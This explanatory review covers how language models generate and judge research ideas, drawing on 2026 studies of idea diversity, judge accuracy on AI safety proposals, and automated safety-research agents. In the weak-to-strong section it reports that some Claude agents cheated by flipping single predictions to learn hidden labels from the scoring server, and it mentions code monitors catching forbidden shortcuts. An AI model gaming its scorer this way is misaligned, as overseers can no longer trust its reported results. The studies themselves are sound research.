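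Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that models' ideas were less varied in kind than people's. They took 11,683 published papers, identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each one, and gave summaries of those works to nine models. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. People more often aimed to explain a result, measure something or expose a failure. But they had prompted the models to look for gaps across the earlier works, which probably encouraged connections.

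### Feeding results back to the generator

Software can now carry out some research ideas, so a generator can learn from results as well as from comments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code, runs hundreds of experiments in parallel and returns the scores. They gave it two tasks: training a small model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time, and training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

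The first approach was an evolutionary search. The generator wrote a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and the software tested them all. In the next round, half the ideas were variants of those that had beaten the starting method, and the other half had to be completely different from earlier ones. The share of variants grew with each later round. This approach therefore deferred evaluation only until each batch was written, not until the search ended.

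Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It cut training time on the second problem from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The feedback itself seems to have helped, since in a test with GPT-5 on the second problem, the search did better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

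Most of the ideas did no better than the starting method. On the mathematics problem, their average accuracy was between 44% and 48%, depending on the model and the type of idea. The gain came from a few exceptions. Some of that gain may be specific to this set-up, because the search chose ideas by their scores on one set of problems, and Si and colleagues didn't test whether the chosen ideas worked elsewhere.

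The second method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself to produce more ideas that score well. Ideas that failed to run scored zero. The average score on the mathematics problem rose from 0.25 to 0.34, but the best score did not clearly improve on either problem. On the training-time problem, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 near the end.

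Si and colleagues suggest that the model settled on simple ideas because they reliably earned some reward. Ideas it had reasoned about for longer more often failed to run, probably because they were more complex, so it began to reason less. This is the clearest evidence here that a feasibility check during generation can reduce variety. The researchers briefly tried penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped.

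Failures can make a generator cautious even without retraining. In the single long project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent avoided risks after its ideas failed. The paper suggests requiring the agent, at regular intervals, to try a mechanism it hasn't tried before, however unlikely it thinks the mechanism is to work. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) instead randomizes the choice of idea. One model proposes candidates using verbalized sampling, and the software picks one at random instead of always taking the model's favourite. Another model writes the code.

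Agents can also narrow their search before they have any results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions from existing papers. The agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had set a minimum time for exploration. People who wrote the original papers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts.

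*FML-bench* (2026) compared research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Building on the current best solution tended to work better when there were many ways to improve it, and searching more broadly when there were few. A group that has no good deception test yet probably has few ways to improve its current best one, which favors a broader search.

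### When to check feasibility

A feasibility check before generation ends can remove unusual ideas even if it is accurate on average. Suppose a system has 90 ordinary ideas, each with a 20% chance of working, and 10 unusual ones, each with a 5% chance. A judge who discards everything below 10% removes all the unusual ideas. The expected number of successes falls only from 18.5 to 18, but if the ideas succeed or fail independently, there was about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of the unusual ones would have worked.

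The reviews that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest which ideas such a judge would discard. AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but nobody carried out the proposals, and the execution study gives little reason to trust such predictions. Model judges may be even less reliable, since *Ideation Arena* (2026) found that they disagree with experts especially on feasibility.

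Delaying critique until the set of ideas is complete protects unusual ideas for longer, but it doesn't make judgements on paper more accurate. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) describe a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing the version that researchers had actually carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a literature search didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better. But researchers often change an idea because an experiment went wrong, and a judge who sees only the final text doesn't know what they learned.

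*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) proposes spending a fixed budget on refining a set of ideas before running expensive experiments. It measured the improvement with model judges, so its results don't show that the refined ideas would work better in experiments.

For the deception tests, it would make sense to let the generator finish a batch of proposals, then use estimates of the resources each would need to revise them rather than discard them. The group could next run small pilots of as many different tests as its resources allow, with a few places reserved for unusual ones. The two-language test might need only 50 questions and one pair of languages to show whether translation errors are large enough to hide the effect. The group would give the results to the generator before it starts the next batch.

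A failed pilot doesn't always mean the idea was bad. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code.

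## How well a late judge can choose among proposals

Few groups can run a pilot for every proposal, so someone has to choose which ones to try. Deferred evaluation leaves this choice to the end, so a long, varied list is worth producing only if the judge can find the good ideas in it. Brainstorming groups mostly could not find them, and their favourites were no better than their average idea.

### What a judge's accuracy is worth

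The gain from a late choice depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality of the ideas. If both are normally distributed, an idea that scores 2 standard deviations above the mean is on average only 2r above it in quality. The top score among n independent ideas is on average E(n), the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore, in standard deviations above the mean,

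expected quality of the pick = r × E(n)

E(n) is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from 10 ideas to 1,000 only about doubles it.

Studies of judges rarely report r. They usually report pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge prefers the better of two ideas. For two ideas drawn at random, the difference in scores also has a correlation of r with the difference in quality. Two normally distributed variables with that correlation have the same sign with a known probability, so

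pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

On a test of AI safety proposals described below, the best model's accuracy was 60%, which implies an r of about 0.31. The estimate for human researchers was 77%, which implies an r of about 0.75. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the judge's pick would be.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Pick from 10 ideas | Pick from 100 | Pick from 1,000 |
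|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The judge with 77% accuracy gains more from 10 ideas than the judge with 60% accuracy gains from 1,000. Near-copies don't count towards n, so the gap between short and long lists is even smaller when the generator repeats itself. But if a few research ideas are far better than a normal distribution would allow, long lists are worth more than the table shows, provided the judge can recognise those few.

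### When early critique is worth its cost

The same formula gives a rough test of whether to defer critique. Suppose critique during generation raises the average quality of ideas by d but also makes them more alike in quality, cutting the spread from 1 to 1 − s. The judge's pick is then worth d + r × E(n) × (1 − s), compared with r × E(n) without the critique. Early critique is therefore worth it when

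d > r × E(n) × s

For example, if early critique cuts the spread in quality among 100 ideas by a fifth, it must also raise their average quality to improve the final choice. The increase must exceed 0.16 standard deviations if the judge is 60% accurate, and 0.38 if the judge is 77% accurate. Early critique is more attractive with a poor judge, who could not have made much use of the lost variety.

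This is only an illustration. It assumes normal distributions, the same number of independent ideas either way, and a judge whose r doesn't change. The last assumption is doubtful. If the judge's errors stay the same size while the ideas become closer in quality, r falls, and the two thresholds rise to about 0.27 and 0.53. But critique could also raise r by making proposals easier to understand. The experiments on revision loops don't provide a value for s, because they measured how much ideas differed in content, and s is the spread of their quality.

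### A test with AI safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows. Each proposal described a four-month project for one or two people, on topics such as how to keep an AI system safe even if it works against its users.

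Claude Opus 4.6 read these proposals and worked backwards to questions that might have prompted them. One question was what research would help when defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The researchers discarded vague questions and ones that gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals in answer to the questions and repeatedly kept the ones it rated best, which left 135.

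Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might write). They also said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after the discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. The proposals could answer the same question or different ones. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

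The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none clearly beat guessing. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. They drew one of these scores at random for each proposal and checked whether the proposal that the first researcher preferred got the higher score. It did in 77% of cases. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

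A judge choosing among deception tests has to compare answers to the same question, and models seem to be especially bad at this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined different questions and 60% overall, so it must have gotten only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. That is well below chance, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did. The question seemed to drive 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This habit is partly useful in a real pipeline, because a group that asks for deception tests doesn't want a good proposal about something else. But a designer could check relevance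 first and then have the judge compare the relevant proposals without seeing the question.

Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points, so a judge should see every pair in both orders.

### How often researchers agree

Agreement among the researchers rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% afterwards, but the second figure counts only judgements made with strong confidence. The table separates the discussion from the exclusion of less confident judgements, using agreement with researchers in the other discussion pair on proposals for the same question.

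| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

When judgements at all levels of confidence are taken together, discussion did not make researchers agree more with people outside it. Agreement rose only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons. For the rest, researchers agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. The 77% figure therefore describes the cases in which people can choose well, but a group with ten deception tests has to decide about the other cases too.

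Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing.

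These causes need different remedies. A small pilot might show whether a technique carries over, but no experiment can determine how much novelty is worth. Confusing text is the easiest problem to fix, since a critic could have the generator rewrite an unclear proposal before any judge sees it. This would improve selection without changing the idea.

### Why the conversion to r is too generous

The 60% and 77% accuracies are higher than the two judges would get on random pairs, because the filter removed close calls, which are the hardest to judge. A judge choosing from a full list has to decide those too.

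In an earlier stage of the study, among strongly held judgements about proposals for different questions, researchers agreed 79% of the time when the scores differed by at least two points, but only 64% of the time when they differed by at least one. The first figure implies an r of 0.79 and the second 0.43, so the gain from choosing among 100 ideas falls from about 2.0 standard deviations to 1.1. Baig and colleagues don't give the equivalent figures for models. If Fable 5's r of 0.31 also fell by almost half, the model would gain only about 0.4 standard deviations from choosing among 100 ideas.

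Agreement between researchers can understate how well each one judges true quality, because the labels are opinions and contain errors. If two researchers' scores each have a correlation of r with true quality and their mistakes are independent, their scores have a correlation of only r² with each other. On that assumption, 64% agreement would mean that each researcher's r was about 0.65. However, researchers who work in the same field and read the same papers probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make r lower.

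Opus 4.6 had also discarded the proposals it judged worst. This removed most of the obviously bad ideas that a model could catch, so models might be more useful for a first pass through an unfiltered list than their scores suggest.

The sample is also small. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result is compatible with any r from 0 to 0.59.

### General ability and the effort allowed

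Models that are better at other work do not seem to be better at choosing among proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks at the time. With 92 overlapping pairs, a model that guesses will often score a few points below 50%, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model's preferences are the opposite of the researchers'.

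One objection to the comparison is that the researchers and models worked under different conditions. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens and had nobody to talk to. Before the discussion, the researchers' agreement with one another was also barely above chance. A fairer conclusion is that the models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague and felt sure of their answer.

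A reasoning model may not need a partner, because with enough time it could argue both sides itself. There is some support for this from Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But no other model improved with effort in both formats. Baig and colleagues did not test discussion between models, which could still help, for example by catching misreadings.

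Ten minutes is also a short time for a person to judge a four-month project. More time might raise the researchers' agreement as well as the models' scores, and nobody has tested how the gap would change.

### Approving unsound proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower judgement of whether the planned experiments could support the intended conclusion. It used submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR from 2022 to 2026 whose reviewers agreed on how sound the work was. A model extracted the research plan from each paper and left out the results. The final set has 641 plans from papers that reviewers rated as sound and 458 from papers rated as unsound.

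Twelve models judged the plans under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict prompt told the model to call a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Average share of plans approved | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound plans | 74.0% | 19.9% |

The strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound plans was about 18 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16 under the strict one. If half of 100 plans are sound, the models approve 46 sound plans and 37 unsound ones under the standard prompt. Under the strict prompt, they approve 18 sound plans and 10 unsound ones, so the group avoids 27 unsound projects but loses 28 sound ones.

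The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 did best under the standard prompt, rejecting 65% of unsound plans and approving 75% of sound ones, but it rejected every plan under the strict prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt.

The original reviewers had read full papers, including results, so they may have marked down some good plans because the experiments failed. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. A system that retrieved related literature approved a similar share, even with a strict threshold.

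The models did notice gross errors. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound plans with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flawed plans that the models approved seem to have subtler problems, such as a missing comparison with a simpler method.

A general tendency to approve does less harm to a late judge than to an early one. An early judge accepts or rejects each deception test as it arrives, so it needs the right threshold, and these results suggest that the threshold depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. If every score is too high by the same amount, a late judge can still rank the complete list correctly. This is an argument for postponing selection, though Ho and colleagues didn't test whether models could rank the plans.

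### Novelty verdicts that change with the prompt

Ranking doesn't solve the problem if the order depends on the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models judge which of two research ideas was more novel. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR paper that reviewers had praised for originality. The other came either from a low-rated paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had simply been told to generate a novel idea in the same area.

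These comparisons should be easy. A computer science professor judged 30 of the pairs with AI-generated ideas, without knowing the sources, and preferred the published idea every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got most of those 30 pairs wrong.

The models' verdicts depended on small changes in wording. One prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another left out the reviewers and was simply a request for the novel idea. Omitting the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with AI-generated ideas by 53 percentage points and changed its verdict on 56% of those pairs. On pairs of human ideas, its accuracy changed by only about 7 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's changed by 21 points.

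A designer who tests a judge on published papers could therefore choose one that becomes unreliable on generated ideas. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict, because some changes helped one model and hurt another.

Lowering the models' reasoning effort usually made little difference to how well they judged ideas, and showing them related papers helped only some of them. In one case, a model agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but dismissed it as a mere combination after seeing one paper on each concept. In another case, a model first recognised an idea as a routine mixture of known parts, then called it novel after the search found no paper with the same mixture. Search did help Google's Co-Scientist recognise ideas that scientists had already published. It seems more useful for finding an existing idea than for deciding how much a new combination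 is worth.

Two systems built specially to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. They cost up to 32 times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, which is closer to what a late judge has to do. Changing only the prompt reversed or otherwise changed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, but when two prompts led to opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict was wrong.

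### Predicting citations and results

Tests based on experts' opinions reward a judge for agreeing with experts. Another approach is to compare predictions with what happened later.

*TastyBench* ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in the 15 months after publication. Models then compared summaries of the papers in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the order. The researchers acknowledge that citations are a doubtful measure of quality, because they also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper. The test also had no human comparison, so it can't show that people would do better.

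*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast several later outcomes, including citations and conference awards. Letting models search an archive of earlier papers raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on citations, but only slightly on awards. The awards task was to place papers in one of four tiers, and the best of 11 models was right for 34% of papers that came out after the archive's cutoff date. Searching helped much more on questions about what individual professors would work on next, where it raised accuracy by about 60 points. Extra effort seems to help when the answer depends on facts a model can look up, which may be why it did so little for most judges of safety proposals.

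For a research group, the most useful prediction is whether a method will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave judges two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and had them predict which would do better on benchmarks, using published experiments as the answer key. Models without special training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with help from a literature search, picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

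People did about as poorly at the task as the untrained models. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 49% of the time and the trained system 64%. The system also scored 64% on a set of unpublished ideas, some of them written by AI. This second result is a better guide to the system's value in a pipeline than the 77%. It implies an r of about 0.4, at which picking from a list of 100 would gain about 1 standard deviation.

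These results suggest that the weakness is partly a lack of training on outcomes, which developers could fix where such data exist. Researchers can easily record whether a new method raises a benchmark score, but they can't collect 6,000 examples of whether a deception test would catch a future model that hides its intentions.

Models do much better when they can learn from experiments as they go. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times as efficient. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) likewise found that the newest models design better studies than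 those a leading researcher has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

A low score on a test of proposals doesn't mean a model is a poor researcher in general. A model that designs a bad experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can try something else, but a late judge who picks a bad deception test gets no such feedback until someone runs the test. This is one reason to choose several tests for small pilots instead of one for a full project.

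### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

The selection formula assumes that a judge's errors are independent of how the generator produced its ideas. This is unlikely when the same model does both jobs. Suppose a model wrongly treats a probe trained on one kind of lie as able to detect every other kind. It will write proposals that depend on this mistake and then rate them highly when it acts as the judge. A longer list gives it more chances to choose a proposal that looks good for the wrong reason.

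Shared mistakes also limit how much a group can gain from several judges. Suppose ten judges, each with 60% pairwise accuracy, score 100 ideas, and the group averages their scores.

| How much of the judges' error they share | r of the average score | Gain from 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| Half of its variance | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Ten judges with independent errors would be almost as good as one judge with 77% accuracy, but ten that share all their errors are no better than one of them. Running the same model ten times removes the random variation between runs but not the errors the model makes consistently. Different models help only as far as their mistakes differ, and the similarity of their ideas is a reason to expect some of their mistakes to overlap.

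Little direct evidence shows how large the problem is for research proposals. Sternlicht and colleagues found one possible shared weakness. When they removed the prompt's warning against rewarding trivial combinations, every judge became worse at comparing human ideas with AI-generated ones, while comparisons between human ideas changed little. Generated ideas may rely more on combinations that look novel to a model but not to an expert. This weakness may not be specific to the generator, because the judges included models from another company.

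The results from TASTE also suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one model family. Opus 4.6 wrote and filtered the proposals, so if Claude models shared its particular mistakes, models from other companies should have had an advantage as judges. They didn't, and the best score came from another Claude model. But the margins of error are wide, and models from different companies could make the same mistakes. A better test would have several models generate proposals, have each model judge all of them, and check whether models overrate their own family's proposals relative to expert ratings or experimental results.

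### Human reviewers and unusual ideas

Having people make the final choice avoids some of these problems, but expert reviewers have their own biases. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at a research university that assigned reviewers to proposals at random and produced 2,130 reviews. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The random assignment matters because reviewers normally choose or receive proposals that suit them, which makes it hard to separate the reviewer's effect from the proposal's quality.

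A judge biased against novelty can reject the unusual ideas that deferred evaluation kept on the list. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are unusual and that they are as good as the others on average. If the judge scores them half a standard deviation too low, the chance that one of them ranks first falls from 10% to about 3%. With 10 ideas, one of them unusual, the chance falls only to about 4%, so the same bias is slightly more harmful with a longer list.

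Low scores for novel proposals aren't necessarily mistakes, since novel projects may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues studied how reviewers scored proposals, not how the projects turned out. But they argue that the low scores are more consistent with a bias in how people evaluate unfamiliar ideas than with random error or self-interest.

Criticism from other reviewers can make judges more cautious still. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in real grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. Reviewers scored a proposal, saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then change their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their explanations show that seeing lower scores led them to look for further weaknesses.

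This complicates the case for having judges discuss proposals. In TASTE, discussion among confident researchers raised their agreement with people outside the discussion, so partners persuading each other can't fully explain the increase. But if discussion makes everyone more sensitive to flaws, separate pairs could agree more because they had become cautious in the same way, without choosing any better.

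Judges could get some of the benefit of discussion with less of this risk by scoring proposals alone and then discussing only factual points, such as misreadings and earlier work. The group could keep the original scores and let judges change them only if they name the fact that changed their mind. If an objection points to a fixable problem, the group should also send it back to the generator instead of just letting it lower the other judges' scores.

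## Research agents working on AI safety problems

Judging ideas before testing them matters less when a group can test each one within hours. Research agents, which run experiments as well as propose them, can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work. The agent also sees the results, so experiments serve as critique as well as a way to select ideas. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies of such agents working on AI safety problems.

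### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the examples, sometimes wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to get better predictions from a student with 4 billion parameters. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

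PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75, and a method that only gets it to 60% has a PGR of 0.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but shared findings and code with the others through a forum and a storage system. The agents had no access to the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

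Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Some agents also cheated, for instance by flipping the prediction for a single example and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks.

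Tests on new data are more informative. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up, it had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about whether the 0.97 method would transfer.

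### Giving each agent its own direction

The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The other team got no directions. The team with directions improved faster and finished higher, although the team without them still reached almost three times the human baseline.

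To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. At each step, they calculated the entropy of the distribution of agents across families, as in the Vendi score but with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family, about 1.6 if they split evenly among three, and about 3.2, the maximum for nine agents, if each works on a different one. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of families.

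Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Directions kept them spread out. Giving each session its own persona had a similar effect, but the variety from directions came with better results.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It involved only one team of each kind, and agents in a team read one another's findings, so there are effectively two cases rather than eighteen. The directions also gave the agents information, since the researchers had presumably picked approaches they thought worth trying. A third team whose agents all got the same direction would help show whether the variety of the directions or the advice in them made the difference.

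### Planning ahead of the experiments

Wen and colleagues also describe patterns from earlier development runs, which they did not confirm at full scale. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick check, training fully and analysing the results. Without the workflow, agents often tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting full training.

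Another of these runs is closer to a test of deferred evaluation. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, instead of letting agents develop ideas from vague directions as they worked. The results were much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept using computing time they could have redirected after the first bad results.

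This is evidence against planning a whole research programme before seeing any data, but not against writing several candidates before each experiment, because the pool was both more specific and written earlier than in the usual set-up.

The development runs also suggest that the reasons for a result are more useful than its score. An evolutionary search that keeps and varies ideas based on their PGR may abandon an approach because one training run became unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, change a setting and try again, so the experiment serves as critique as well as selection.

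### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems in August. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model:

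1. Four other agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Each agent read the guide and the team's results so far, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods.
3. It wrote up its first choice as a short paper, before it had any results.
4. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
5. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
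6. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that the whole team could read.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but 10% on a third would score 43%, so agents had little to gain from neglecting one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

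The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, and their results ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 was allowed to design only the training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than April's production trial, but the agent worked directly on the large model, so the trial doesn't show that methods found on small models transfer to larger ones.

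### Starting from a human idea

Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas to begin with. They could learn from each result, while the people submitted a plan and never saw it tested. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, compared with one to seven human ideas. The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, but according to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

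The researchers then gave human ideas to new teams of agents. In 30 runs, every agent in the team started from the same human idea. Each agent had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

This result doesn't contradict the April study, because in these 60 runs the researchers varied who supplied a team's starting idea, whereas in April they varied how far apart the agents started.

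Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran a smaller experiment that varied the spread of starting points, and its results are harder to reconcile with April. They tested three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. One kind got no human idea, one got a single idea that all five agents shared, and one got five different ideas, one per agent. No kind of team did clearly better than the others, though the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

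The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (roughly 3.7 effective families) compared with 1.5 bits (roughly 2.8) for a shared idea. But the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits (1.3 families).

There are several possible explanations for the different results:

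- **The variety may not have lasted long enough.** April's vague directions kept the agents apart, while August's agents soon left their starting ideas. An agent told to use interpretability tools can keep inventing new methods that fit, but an agent given one finished method may run out of ways to improve it.
- **The obvious approach may have been better in August.** The literature already contains strong defences against jailbreaks, and every agent could read the same survey of them. In April, the best published method had scored only 0.23, so agents had more to gain from looking elsewhere.
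- **April's result may have been partly luck.** It came from one team of each kind, compared with seven in August.

Nobody has tested these explanations. A useful experiment would give vague directions to some of August's teams and specific ideas to others, and require agents to keep to them for a fixed number of attempts.

### Do agents converge because they share?

The August agents mostly used one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Copying from the leaderboard could explain this, but so could the agents' shared knowledge and the survey they had all read.

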